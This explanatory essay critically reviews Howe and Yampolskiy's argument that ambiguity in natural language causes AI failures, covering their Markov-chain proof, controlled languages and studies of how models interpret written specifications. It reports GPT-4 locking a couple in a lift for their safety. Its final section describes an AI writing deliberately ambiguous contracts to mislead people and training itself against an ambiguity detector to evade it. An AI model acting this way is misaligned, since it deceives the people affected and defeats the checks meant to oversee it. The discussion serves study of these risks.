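# Howe and Yampolskiy on ambiguous communication as a source of AI failure

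## What Howe and Yampolskiy claim about language and AI

Many words and sentences in natural languages are ambiguous, meaning that they have more than one interpretation. In 2021 William Howe of Johns Hopkins University and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued that people cannot avoid this ambiguity when they use natural language, and that it could therefore cause failures when people and AI systems communicate. A system may misinterpret an ambiguous instruction, and a more capable system might also choose ambiguous wording on purpose to mislead its readers.

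Howe and Yampolskiy make their argument in a short paper, *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems* (2021), published in the proceedings of an AI safety workshop (CEUR volume 2916). The workshop met online in August 2021 alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Some version of the paper probably existed a year earlier, since the website DeepAI lists the same abstract with an August 2020 date and Yampolskiy's name first, and the published paper cites nothing later than 2020. The language models they discuss are therefore BERT and GPT-2, and their remarks about what AI can do describe that period.

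Howe and Yampolskiy's argument involves three separate claims. The first, that ambiguity is inevitable, is about language. The second is that misinterpretation is inevitable, meaning that hearers will at some point adopt a reading the speaker did not intend. This claim is about hearers, since an ambiguous sentence does no harm if the hearer picks the right reading. The third is that misinterpretation is dangerous, which depends on what the hearer has the power to do. Howe and Yampolskiy offer a proof only for the first claim, using a small probabilistic model of conversation, and they build up to the proof with examples.

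### Levels of ambiguity

The examples range from the sounds of speech to the intentions of speakers. Continuous speech has no reliable gaps between words, so a listener can divide the same sounds in more than one way. For example, "recognize speech" sounds very like "wreck a nice beach". Speech recognition software selects the most probable string of words given the sound, so it may output a common phrase when the speaker said an unusual one.

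Howe and Yampolskiy's example of ambiguous sentence structure is the order "Eliminate the target with a bomb." "With a bomb" can modify "eliminate", which makes the bomb the weapon, or "the target", which means the target has the bomb and leaves the choice of weapon open. Such ambiguities multiply quickly. The Stanford linguist Thomas Wasow notes in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated* that "We saw a man in a strange hat with a telescope" has five possible structures, and that a 1980s parsing program found 455 for a single request to list the sales of certain products. Other structural ambiguities last only until the end of the sentence. A reader who begins "Because Bill drinks wine" tends to take wine as the thing Bill drinks, and has to start again if the next words are "is never kept in the house".

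Scope concerns which part of a sentence governs which. "No student solved exactly two problems" can mean that no student had a score of two, or that there were exactly two problems no student solved. If every student in a class solves the same nine problems out of ten, the first reading is true and the second is false, because only one problem went unsolved.

A single word can have opposite meanings, as "dust" does when it means removing fine particles from a shelf or adding them to a cake. It can also be unclear what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Such a sentence pair is called a Winograd schema. Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed these schemas in 2012 as a test of machine understanding because grammar alone doesn't determine what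 the pronoun refers to. In this example, the reader has to know how containers work. Models were already about 90 percent accurate on the existing sets of schemas when Howe and Yampolskiy wrote, a result the two attributed largely to bias.

Howe and Yampolskiy mention irony and sarcasm as ambiguities at the level of the speaker's intention, but they give no example. One would be "Nice work", said to someone who has just dropped a tray of glasses. Each word is clear, but the hearer must still decide whether the speaker means it.

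### What context leaves open

All of these are ambiguities in a sentence on its own. Communication suffers only from residual ambiguity, which is what remains after the hearer has used all the available context. The philosopher Steven Bartlett (1978) made much the same distinction in *Lower Bounds of Ambiguity and Redundancy*, where he said that confusion arises when several meanings are possible and the context does not determine which one the speaker intends. His example is a shop sign, "We sell alligator shoes", which confuses only customers who cannot see whether the shop serves people or pets.

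An instruction is underspecified if it omits something the hearer needs to carry it out as intended, even if each word is clear. "Order more printer paper" has only one plausible reading, but it leaves out the size and quantity. Someone could resolve every ambiguous word in an instruction without supplying any of the missing information, so an argument about ambiguity does not by itself cover underspecification.

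Nearly all of Howe and Yampolskiy's examples are ambiguous only in isolation. The object of "dust" makes its meaning clear. Winograd schemas exist because people answer them at once. Howe and Yampolskiy write that humans easily tell homophones such as "the tail of the dog" and "the tale of the dog" apart "provided some context". Only a few sentences on their list remain ambiguous, among them "The tail/tale of the dog was long" and "Who wants the first one?", and even these would give little trouble to a hearer who could see a dog or a tray of cakes. The order about the bomb is a stronger example, since a soldier who has explosives and sees several people, one of them carrying a bomb, might have no way to choose between its meanings. Howe and Yampolskiy conclude that even human hearers cannot resolve some ambiguities, which is true, but their examples provide little support for it.

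An experiment by Victor Ferreira and colleagues, which Wasow describes, provides better support. One participant had to identify a picture to another from an array that both could see. When the array held a baseball bat and a flying bat, speakers added a word to distinguish them only about 60 percent of the time. Otherwise they just said "bat", although their partner had no way to tell from the situation which one they meant. When the array held two flying bats of different sizes, speakers added "big" or "small" 99 percent of the time. So cooperative people notice that two things are alike far more reliably than they notice that one word covers two things, and they leave residual ambiguity as a result. These figures measure ambiguity rather than misinterpretation, because a partner who hears only "bat" can still ask or guess correctly.

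### Two precursors

Howe and Yampolskiy rely on two older arguments. One comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher who had lost faith in the field's main goal. In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Every competent reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen, and Bar-Hillel held that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so. He was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped launch the field, and who supposed that enough neighbouring words would always fix the meaning of the one in the middle. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who know the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. A word-association rule that translates "The pen was in the inkstand"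 correctly will mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called the idea "utterly chimerical" because it would require a universal encyclopedia and because people know indefinitely many things by inference. For example, anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine.

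A human reader, however, finds no ambiguity in the sentence about the pen. Bar-Hillel's argument is about what machines lack, and that can change. The Cambridge language researcher Margaret Masterman disputed the argument before it was published, contending that "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation was feasible (Masterman 1959). Howe and Yampolskiy wrote that the main thrust of Bar-Hillel's case still stood. Since then, language models trained on enormous amounts of text have learned much of the everyday knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply, so this part of the case has held up poorly. A more modest point in the essay has held up better. Bar-Hillel was willing to concede that such sentences might be rare, but argued that as long as they sometimes occur, a translation service that promises human quality needs a human to check its output.

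The other precursor is a study of conversation, *The inevitability of misunderstandings*, in which Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elda Weizman (1988) analysed two real exchanges. One showed no surface sign of misunderstanding. In the other, at an Israeli family's dinner table, the speakers noticed that they had misunderstood each other and tried to talk it through. In both cases, the participants were left with contradictory ideas of what had happened in the conversation.

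Howe and Yampolskiy take from this work the thesis that "communication is inherently ambiguous", but it supports that thesis less well than it appears to. Blum-Kulka and Weizman explicitly exclude grammatical misunderstandings and study what speakers mean by their utterances in a particular setting. Their evidence therefore bears on the level that Howe and Yampolskiy treat most briefly, and doesn't support the claims about homophones and prepositional phrases. It is also evidence of misunderstanding, which is a stronger claim than ambiguity, and two conversations can show that unresolved misunderstandings occur but can hardly show that they are inevitable.

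### Why languages are ambiguous

Howe and Yampolskiy assume that ambiguity impedes communication, and decline to discuss why it exists. They follow Wasow, Perfors and Beaver in this assumption, who found it strange in *The puzzle of ambiguity* (2005) that ambiguity had persisted even though languages change all the time. Noam Chomsky had cited ambiguity as a reason to doubt that language is well designed for communication.

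Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, think this is backwards. They measure a hearer's uncertainty about the speaker's meaning by its entropy, in bits:

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

Here P(m) is the probability that the speaker intends meaning m. H[M|C] is the average uncertainty left when the hearer knows the context C, and it is lower than H[M] whenever context is informative. For instance, if eight meanings are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits. If the situation rules out six of them, one bit remains, and the words need to supply only that bit. An efficient language does not encode the other two, so its sentences are ambiguous when read without their context, even though they are unambiguous in use.

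Piantadosi and colleagues add that ambiguity lets speakers reuse words that are easy to say and process. In English, German and Dutch they found, as expected, that short and frequent words have more meanings. They judge real confusion rare enough to ignore as a first approximation. Wasow and colleagues had collected real cases in which ambiguity caused trouble but could not estimate how common such cases are, and Wasow later found the efficiency argument convincing. The argument depends on the large assumption that speaker and hearer have nearly the same code and the same ability to use context, which is more plausible for two old friends than for a person and a machine.

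Jordi Fortuny and Bernat Corominas-Murtra (2011), in *On the origin of ambiguity in efficient communication*, derive ambiguity from a balance of effort. The idea goes back to the linguist George Zipf: a speaker would find it easiest to use one word for everything, a hearer would like a separate word for each meaning, and language is the compromise. They make the compromise exact by requiring that the information in the signs, H(S), equal the information the hearer still lacks after receiving them, H(M|S). Since each meaning determines its sign, the two quantities add up to the whole:

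H(M) = H(S) + H(M|S), and therefore H(S) = ½H(M)

The signs carry at most half of the information. For example, if there are four equally likely meanings and two signs, each covering two meanings, a hearer with nothing else to go on will be wrong half the time. This figure describes a code without any context and assumes an equal division of effort. Fortuny and Corominas-Murtra have shown how heavily such a code would depend on outside information, but they have not shown that half of all conversation fails.

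Bartlett, whom Howe and Yampolskiy do not cite, had earlier argued that ambiguity is inevitable because no two people have quite the same experiences. If every word had a single, exact reference, each speaker would have a private vocabulary. Bartlett concluded that removing all ambiguity would end communication.

*Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI communication*, a simulation study from the business school INSEAD by Koçak, Park and Puranam (2021), takes up these differences. Koçak and Puranam's later article, *The Power of Babel* (2024), explains the underlying model, in which a code is a set of associations between labels and things. The study starts from two known causes of misunderstanding. People's codes may differ, as when one person calls a cluster of trees a "wood" and another uses the word only for timber. Or their codes may agree but be ambiguous, as when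 both people use "wood" for either meaning and the hearer picks the wrong one. Each is a handicap by itself, but in the study's computational models, ambiguity could make up for differences between codes. The researchers' "adaptive ambiguity" hypothesis is that a machine will benefit from starting with a moderately ambiguous code with each new user.

Thomas Brochhagen, in *Signaling Under Uncertainty*, suggests that this might work because ambiguous expressions give people who see the context differently some room to adapt to each other over repeated exchanges. That would be little help with a single order that the hearer carries out at once. People may also not want ambiguity. In the simulations of *The evolution of ambiguity in sender—receiver signaling games* (2022), ambiguous codes that worked perfectly emerged as often as unambiguous ones, but pairs of human players in the laboratory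 clearly preferred unambiguous ones.

More recent work on language models raises the opposite worry. Shira Gur-Arieh and coauthors, whose research the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises, say "ambiguity collapse" occurs when a model reduces a word with several meanings to one. They argue that people in law, art and democratic politics often need to keep more than one reading available, and that a model removes that option when it settles on a single reading.

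## The argument that ambiguity is bound to occur

The examples in Howe and Yampolskiy's paper show that ambiguity is common, but not that it has to occur. For that they turn to probability and treat a conversation as a Markov chain, a model of a process that moves between states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Their chain has two states. In state 0 the conversation is ambiguous, in state 1 it is clear, and each new utterance is one step. An ambiguous conversation stays ambiguous with probability α, and a clear one stays clear with probability β. The matrix P collects the four possible moves:

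| | to state 0 (ambiguous) | to state 1 (clear) |
|---|---|---|
| from state 0 (ambiguous) | α | 1 − α |
| from state 1 (clear) | 1 − β | β |

Howe and Yampolskiy assume that all four entries are greater than zero. A clear conversation can stay clear, but a speaker can always introduce an ambiguity. Clarification can remove the ambiguity, but the ambiguity can also persist. To support this last possibility, they cite Blum-Kulka and Weizman's observation that sometimes a speaker doesn't commit to one meaning and neither party does anything about it.

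Howe and Yampolskiy do not say whether state 0 means residual ambiguity or any ambiguity at all, but the model only makes sense for the residual kind. Nobody needs to clarify "dust the shelf", for example, even though it has a second possible reading. If state 0 included every sentence like this, most conversations would be in it most of the time, and no proof would be needed to show that ambiguity occurs.

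A conversation that starts clear is still clear after n turns with probability βⁿ. Since β is greater than zero, a finite conversation always has some chance of staying clear throughout, as Howe and Yampolskiy say. But since β is less than 1, βⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an endless conversation becomes ambiguous at some point with probability 1. An endless conversation that stays clear is conceivable, like a fair coin that lands heads for ever, but its probability is zero.

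Howe and Yampolskiy reach this result through two standard properties of the chain. It is irreducible, meaning it can get from either state to the other, and positive recurrent, meaning it is certain to return to any state it leaves and the average wait is finite. Every irreducible chain with finitely many states is positive recurrent, so the second property requires no extra assumption. It adds to the calculation with βⁿ because it implies that ambiguity keeps coming back at a steady average rate.

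They then suggest that an infinite number of steps may be a good model for a work of fiction, a long speech or a conversation that lasts hours or days. Finally, they apply the model to all human language taken together and conclude that ambiguity is inevitable.

### A worked example

The paper contains no numbers, so suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.2 and β = 0.99. At each turn, a clear conversation then has a 1 percent chance of becoming ambiguous, and an ambiguous one has an 80 percent chance of becoming clear again.

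In the long run, the conversation must enter the ambiguous state as often as it leaves it. If s is the share of turns that are ambiguous, then s(1 − α) = (1 − s)(1 − β), and therefore

s = (1 − β) / (2 − α − β) = 0.01 / 0.81 = 1/81

About 1.2 percent of turns are ambiguous, or one in 81. A conversation that starts clear has a 37 percent chance of staying clear for 100 turns, but only a 0.004 percent chance for 1,000. These figures are very sensitive to β. If β is 0.9999, the chance of 1,000 clear turns rises to about 90 percent. So whether a day's conversation behaves like an infinite one depends on how careful the speakers are, which the proof does not cover.

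Clarification, by contrast, shortens ambiguous spells without delaying the first one. The average spell lasts 1/(1 − α) turns, which is 1.25 turns in the example. If clarification were poor and α were 0.9, spells would last ten turns on average and one turn in 11 would be ambiguous. If clarification resolved almost every ambiguity at the next turn, the share would fall only from one in 81 to about one in 101. In all these cases the first ambiguity arrives after 100 turns on average, because α matters only once the conversation is ambiguous. Good questions from an AI system would therefore help only if it asks them before it acts.

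### Weaknesses of the proof

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that every clear turn carries a fixed chance of ambiguity. Inevitability follows from that premise by multiplication, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the premise. The same proof, with the same matrix, also shows that clarity always returns, so it equally supports the inevitability of unambiguous communication. In the worked example, the conversation is clear for 80 turns out of 81.

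In the proof's defence, all valid proofs draw their conclusions from their premises, and this premise is modest because the chance of ambiguity can be as small as one likes. People do underestimate how small chances accumulate. The symmetry also doesn't help someone who needs every turn to be clear, because a clear turn doesn't cancel an ambiguous one. But the proof only rules out a guarantee of clarity over unlimited time, and novels, speeches and conversations all end. This is a much weaker result than the "impossibility of unambiguous communication" in the paper's title. For human language as a whole, the proof shows only that some of it will be ambiguous, which a single example is enough to establish.

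There is also a gap in the reasoning. Howe and Yampolskiy write that ambiguity is inevitable as long as there is a positive probability of it at every step. That is not enough without their model's further assumption that the probability stays the same. Suppose that the chance of a first ambiguity at step n is 1/(n+1)², so that it is one in 4 at the first step, one in 9 at the second and one in 16 at the third. The chance that the conversation is still clear is then 3/4 after one step, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three. After n steps it is

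(n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

which approaches 1/2. Half of these endless conversations never become ambiguous, although every step carries some risk.

The result depends on whether the chances at all the steps add up to a finite total, as they do here. If the chances were 1/(n+1) instead, their total would grow without limit and ambiguity would again occur with probability 1, even though the risk falls at each step.

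Some decline in the risk is realistic. Two people who work together settle on names for things and don't have to sort out the same confusion twice, whereas a Markov chain has no memory of earlier clarifications. But the proof is easy to repair, because it only needs the risk never to drop below some fixed minimum, however small. New topics and new people keep bringing new ambiguities. To escape the conclusion in the way just described, speakers would have to reduce the risk to about one in a million by the thousandth turn and one in a trillion by the millionth, and nobody speaks English that carefully. The repair is less convincing for two machines that exchange a fixed set of messages.

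To avoid ambiguity altogether, one would have to ensure that its probability was zero at every step. Howe and Yampolskiy call this "computationally intractable", which is the weakest step in their argument. Computer scientists usually use that phrase for problems that a computer could solve in principle, but only with an impractical amount of time or memory. To show that a problem is intractable, one has to state it precisely and show how much computation it needs, and the paper does neither. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the result as proven "under strict assumptions". Their survey has a category for intractability, but they put this result under induction, which covers limits on what one can infer from finite experience.

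Howe and Yampolskiy may well be right that nobody can guarantee zero ambiguity in ordinary English, but for a reason that has little to do with computation. To be certain that a sentence is unambiguous for a particular hearer, a speaker would have to consider every possible reading and check that the hearer can rule out all but one. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) described the automatic interpretation of natural language as "AI-complete", meaning that no complete solution was in sight. Language models have since made much of that problem easier. But a speaker also has to know what the hearer knows, and more computing power does not supply that information if the speaker has no access to it.

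Finally, the model includes ambiguity, but it has no state in which the hearer picks the wrong reading or anyone gets hurt. The proof treats systems alike even if some would cause harm far more often than others. Suppose that one ambiguous turn in 1,000 causes harm. In the worked example, that means harm about once in 81,000 turns. A system that handles a million turns a day would cause harm about 12 times a day, while one that takes 100 orders a year would cause harm about once every 810 years.

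One could extend the chain to include harm. If every ambiguous turn has at least some fixed chance of causing harm, then harm occurs with probability 1 in an endless conversation, and if the harm is irreversible, the chain never leaves that state. This is probably the best use of the proof for AI safety, but it needs extra premises about how hearers interpret ambiguous sentences and what they are able to do. The same reasoning implies that anyone who flew for ever would eventually die in a plane crash, but people still fly because crashes are rare. The comparison is weaker where a single failure would be a catastrophe, which is the case that worries Yampolskiy.

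### Controlled natural languages

The risk of ambiguity is easy to eliminate if the language is small enough. Two people who agree in advance that one knock means "yes" and two mean "no" have very little to misunderstand. Eliminating the risk is difficult in a language that still lets people say useful things.

Howe and Yampolskiy describe controlled natural languages as attempts to restrict people to a "wholly unambiguous subset" of an existing language. If English had such a subset, people could avoid ambiguity by using only that subset, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that avoiding ambiguity is intractable.

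Kuhn defines a controlled natural language more broadly, as a deliberately constructed language that restricts the vocabulary, grammar or meanings of one natural language while remaining largely understandable to people who speak it. He found 100 based on English, and many reduce ambiguity without eliminating it. The machinery maker Caterpillar introduced one in 1971 for its service manuals. It had 800 to 1,000 words with one meaning each, so that "right" could only be the opposite of "left". The company gave it up in 1982, partly because it could not enforce the rules in its own documents. Air traffic controllers in the United States have more than 300 fixed sentence patterns, but they can switch to full English when no pattern fits. The Australian Army Research Centre says that armies also standardise their English to reduce misunderstanding, but it doubts that this can make AI systems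 that take orders in natural language suitable for high-stakes tasks.

Kuhn sorts the languages into five classes of precision, with ordinary English at the bottom and formal logic at the top. A language reaches the third class when a machine can interpret it reliably. No language in that class or higher can express everything English can. Across the survey, more precise languages tend to be less expressive (a rank correlation of −0.66).

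Attempto Controlled English (ACE), the example that Howe and Yampolskiy cite, is in the second-highest class. In *Attempto*, Schwitter and Fuchs presented it as a way to write software specifications that people can read and a computer can execute. A program translates each ACE sentence into a formula of first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some". According to *Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2008), ACE excludes some ambiguous sentence structures and offers unambiguous alternatives. For the rest, fixed rules select one reading, and a writer who wants another has to rephrase the sentence. The program can paraphrase the selected reading to help the writer check it. For "A customer inserts a card that is valid and has a code", the paraphrase says that the customer has the code. A writer who means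 that the card has the code must write "and that has a code".

Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* would also resolve the ambiguity in the order to eliminate the target with a bomb. An ACE command has to name its addressee, but the order would need no other change. Since a prepositional phrase always modifies the verb in ACE, the bomb is the weapon. A commander who meant the other reading would have to write "the target that carries a bomb". Under another rule, a phrase with "the" introduces something new if nothing earlier in the text matches it, so "John goes to the bank" means that he goes to some bank. In the same way, "the target" would mean some target unless an earlier sentence had mentioned one. The order would then be unambiguous, but it would be dangerous because it wouldn't specify which target to eliminate.

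A single official reading also does not prevent misinterpretation. Fuchs and colleagues give the example "A man sees a girl with a green dress". English speakers assume that the girl is wearing the dress, but ACE attaches "with a green dress" to "sees", as it would "with a telescope". Someone who forgets this rule will tell the machine something they did not mean, even though the language has no structural ambiguity. The paraphrase may reveal the mistake, but only if the writer reads it carefully.

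The words can still be ambiguous too. The program treats nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as symbols with no meaning of their own. Fuchs and colleagues say that only the human writer or reader gives them meaning, so "bank" could still mean a riverbank. Writers can add definitions, such as "Every narcissist likes himself", but the program does not interpret the words in those either. Kuhn deliberately leaves this problem out of his classification. Connecting symbols to things in the world, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, is as much a problem for formal logic as for English.

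Controlled languages also have to work for people. Kuhn's *An Evaluation Framework for Controlled Natural Languages* reports an experiment with 64 students who had no higher education in logic or computer science. They had about 20 minutes to learn each language, and were asked which statements about simple diagrams of people, objects and relations were true. They found ACE easier to understand than a formal notation designed to be readable. But this result only compares ACE with logic, and someone who gives orders in English would want to know how a controlled language compares with English.

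Zaroukian and Bakdash made that comparison in *Human understanding of information represented in natural versus artificial language*, using similar diagrams and a different controlled English, also designed to be unambiguous. It renders "Tom doesn't see an aquarium" as "it is false that the person Tom sees the aquarium a1". Without a time limit, 103 online participants were about as accurate in the controlled language as in ordinary English, but roughly two seconds slower. When another 101 people had ten seconds per statement, accuracy in the controlled language fell below accuracy in English, and on the more complex controlled-language statements it was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The participants had almost no training, and practice might narrow the gap. Even so, many of them apparently had no firm reading of sentences that the machine could read in only one way.

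Researchers have applied the same idea to prompts for language models. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025) introduces CNL-P, a controlled language for prompts with a precise grammar, along with a tool that checks for errors and an AI agent that converts ordinary English into CNL-P. The agent saves users from learning the language, but it has to interpret their English first. If it picks the wrong reading, it will produce a precise statement of something the user did not mean.

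*PromptMN* (Dovdon, 2026) keeps prompts in English but labels their parts, such as the goal, the constraints and the expected output. Several leading models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, correctly followed such prompts without special training, even prompts with loops and conditions, but Dovdon has not yet tested the method at scale. The text after each label is still natural language and can be as ambiguous as before. The labels may help more with underspecification, because a user who sees an empty space for constraints may notice that they haven't given any.

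### Prefix codes

Howe and Yampolskiy also suggest that prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, could be a useful tool. For example, let A = 0, B = 10 and C = 11, and suppose a receiver gets the string 01011. The first digit, 0, is the codeword for A, and no other codeword starts with 0, so the receiver reads A. The next digit, 1, is not a codeword, but 10 is, which gives B. The remaining 11 gives C. The string can only mean ABC, although nothing marks where one letter ends and the next begins.

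Without this property, a code can be ambiguous. If A were 0, B were 01 and C were 1, the string 01 could mean either B or AC. This is the same problem as with "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", and prefix codes solve it completely.

Prefix codes do not resolve the other kinds of ambiguity. A receiver who has decoded ABC still needs to know what A means, and if A stands for "bank", the code does not indicate which kind. Computers already store most English text in a prefix code, UTF-8, which turns each character into one or more bytes. A machine can recover every letter of "Eliminate the target with a bomb" from those bytes without error, but the order still has two meanings.

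Howe and Yampolskiy acknowledge that natural language would need "a more complex coding scheme". One could assign codewords to whole meanings instead of letters, with one for "use a bomb against the target" and another for "eliminate the target that has a bomb". But then the list of meanings would remove the ambiguity, and the prefix property would only separate one message from the next. Someone would have to write the list in advance, and nobody could say anything not on it. Both sides would also have to understand every entry the same way, but Koçak and colleagues expect differences in meaning to be the norm when machines deal with many different people.

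## How ambiguous language leads AI systems to fail

The Markov chain stops at ambiguity, but Howe and Yampolskiy also describe two ways ambiguity can lead to failure. In the first, an AI system acts on a reading the speaker did not intend. In the second, a more capable system uses ambiguity to mislead people. They illustrate both but do not test them, so the evidence has to come from later work.

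### Acting on the wrong reading

Suppose a commander tells an armed robot to "eliminate the target with a bomb," meaning the person who is carrying one. Software turns the speech into text without error, but the robot takes "with a bomb" to describe the weapon it should use. This reading loses the one detail that identified the right person, so the robot may pick someone else. It then drops a bomb where the commander might have expected a single shot. The robot makes no other mistake in language, and it correctly carries out the order as it understood it.

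This causes harm only if the context fails to settle the meaning, the robot picks the wrong reading, it has a bomb, and nobody checks before it acts. Howe and Yampolskiy do not estimate how likely any of these conditions is. They are more careful with another example, a voice-controlled car that mistakes "Drive me up to Oxridge" for "Drive me off a bridge". They point out that this is dangerous only if a spoken command can override the software that keeps the car on the road.

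They also imagine two business partners who have always accepted each other's contracts. One of them leaves the replies to an AI bot trained on that record, and the bot accepts a bad contract. Howe and Yampolskiy use the example to show that the most likely interpretation may not be the correct one, but the contract need not be ambiguous for this to happen. The bot could read every clause correctly and still accept, because its training data contain almost no refusals. The danger is real, but it comes from biased data rather than language. If 99 of 100 past contracts were good, a bot that accepts everything would be right 99 percent of the time and still accept the one contract it should have refused.

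### What current models do with unclear requests

Systems' failure to understand language now explains only part of the first route, though it was a natural explanation in 2021. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could often tell whether a question was ambiguous when asked directly, but rarely asked what the user meant when they simply had to answer. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

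*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews other tests with similar results. In one, ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and the shortfall grew as conversations got longer. In another, which involved underspecification rather than ambiguity, AI agents tended to invent missing details they needed to use a software tool.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) measures the incorrect assumptions models make when answering ambiguous questions. The models answered questions from the AmbigQA collection and could talk to a simulated user first. Without any special strategy, they made 0.81 incorrect assumptions on average and answered 63.5 percent of the questions correctly.

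A model can also fail when the speaker has no single reading in mind. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses words such as "qualified" and "harmful", which have several legitimate readings. After a law banned library books that depict "sex acts", a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for them. A yes or no answer hides the fact that some books, such as the Bible, are borderline. In another case, an American judge asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, because an insurance dispute depended on the answer. The model answered yes to one prompt and no to others, and gave a tidy explanation each time.

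The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It leaves out cases where one meaning is clearly correct, so it does not apply to a commander who knows which target is meant. The Iowa case may not strictly involve misinterpretation. The model decided a question that someone else should have decided, and its answer did not show that there had been a choice.

### Written specifications

The most important case today is the specification of AI behaviour. Developers write long documents in ordinary language about how a model should behave and use them in training, so a misreading of one sentence can affect every conversation the model has.

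He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which GPT-4 played a robot lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After an earlier passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their own safety, then later released them on the grounds that longer confinement might do more harm than good.

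To measure the problem, He and colleagues took 56 rules from an older constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For two, including a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in more than 85 percent.

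Unanimity among five judges is a strict test. If each judge independently departed from the usual reading one time in ten, the panel would be divided in 41 percent of cases. But for the panel to be divided in 85 percent of cases, each judge would have to depart from that reading nearly a third of the time, so the worst rules were very ambiguous.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points on a larger scale. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They then scored how strongly each response from twelve leading models favoured each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

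They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. All five failed to comply on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1 percent of those where OpenAI's models disagreed most. Three models from different companies judged the responses, and they also disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48 percent of 5,000 responses, while OpenAI's o3 found fault with 36 percent. Overall agreement among the judges was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 judged that the response complied because it contained nothing false, but Claude judged that leaving out established theories broke the requirement to be factual.

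These figures are a poor guide to everyday requests because the researchers designed the scenarios to be hard. The researchers also found faults other than ambiguity. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm, and sometimes no response can do both. Clearer wording would not resolve this contradiction. In other cases the text was underspecified. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. All the responses complied with the specification because it did not indicate which kind was better.

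A model can also break a clear rule. Programmers write instruction files for coding agents, with rules such as "Use pnpm, not npm", which specifies the software tool to use. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) excluded instructions that were too vague to enforce. Agents that had the remaining rules only as text complied with 67.0 percent of them, and compliance rose to 88.3 percent when a program checked their work and reported violations. Better wording would not have produced this improvement, so not every departure from a written specification is a failure of language.

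Anthropic's newer constitution, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants instead of listing standalone principles. Reasons can rule out some readings of a rule. A sign that bans vehicles from a park leaves it unclear whether an ambulance may enter. If the sign adds that the ban is meant to keep visitors safe, an ambulance driver on an emergency call can work out the answer. Courts use records of legislative debate in much the same way, and He and colleagues had noted that AI constitutions lacked such a record.

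But the reasons are also written in natural language, and a broad purpose can permit more than a narrow rule. One older principle was that models should prefer responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". A model could take this as permission to override individual users for the greater good, as He and colleagues point out. They also found that models already tend to interpret rules broadly.

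Their experiment offers some indirect evidence that guidance helps. On the five most disputed rules, the judges usually agreed more when the researchers told them how to interpret the rules, for example by sticking to the wording or considering the purpose. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the 12 interpretive strategies increased agreement. However, the researchers gave the judges a method of interpretation, not the reason for each rule. A direct test would compare the same panel's agreement on each rule with and without its reason. Without such a test, it is plausible but unproven that giving reasons narrows the range of interpretations.

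Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating agreement as the goal. Reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, so if all five judges had given the same answer, their agreement would only have hidden a moral choice. This objection is fair for contested values, but it has less force for a rule about which software tool to use, where the author wants one particular thing and the agent only has to find out what it is.

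### Using ambiguity against people

In the second route, the AI system handles ambiguity well. Howe and Yampolskiy suggest that it could write contracts, software requirements or headlines that mislead their readers, either for its own ends or for someone who controls it. For example, a supplier's AI could offer "free repairs and replacement parts". The customer would expect the parts to be free, but the supplier could later say that only the repairs were.

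Howe and Yampolskiy doubt that software for detecting ambiguity would catch such wording for long. They appeal to Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their generalised version, a tool for recognising ambiguity stops being effective once someone applies it to a sufficiently intelligent AI. The AI could exploit the tool by running it over existing text, collecting what it flags, and training itself on the results to write ambiguous language.

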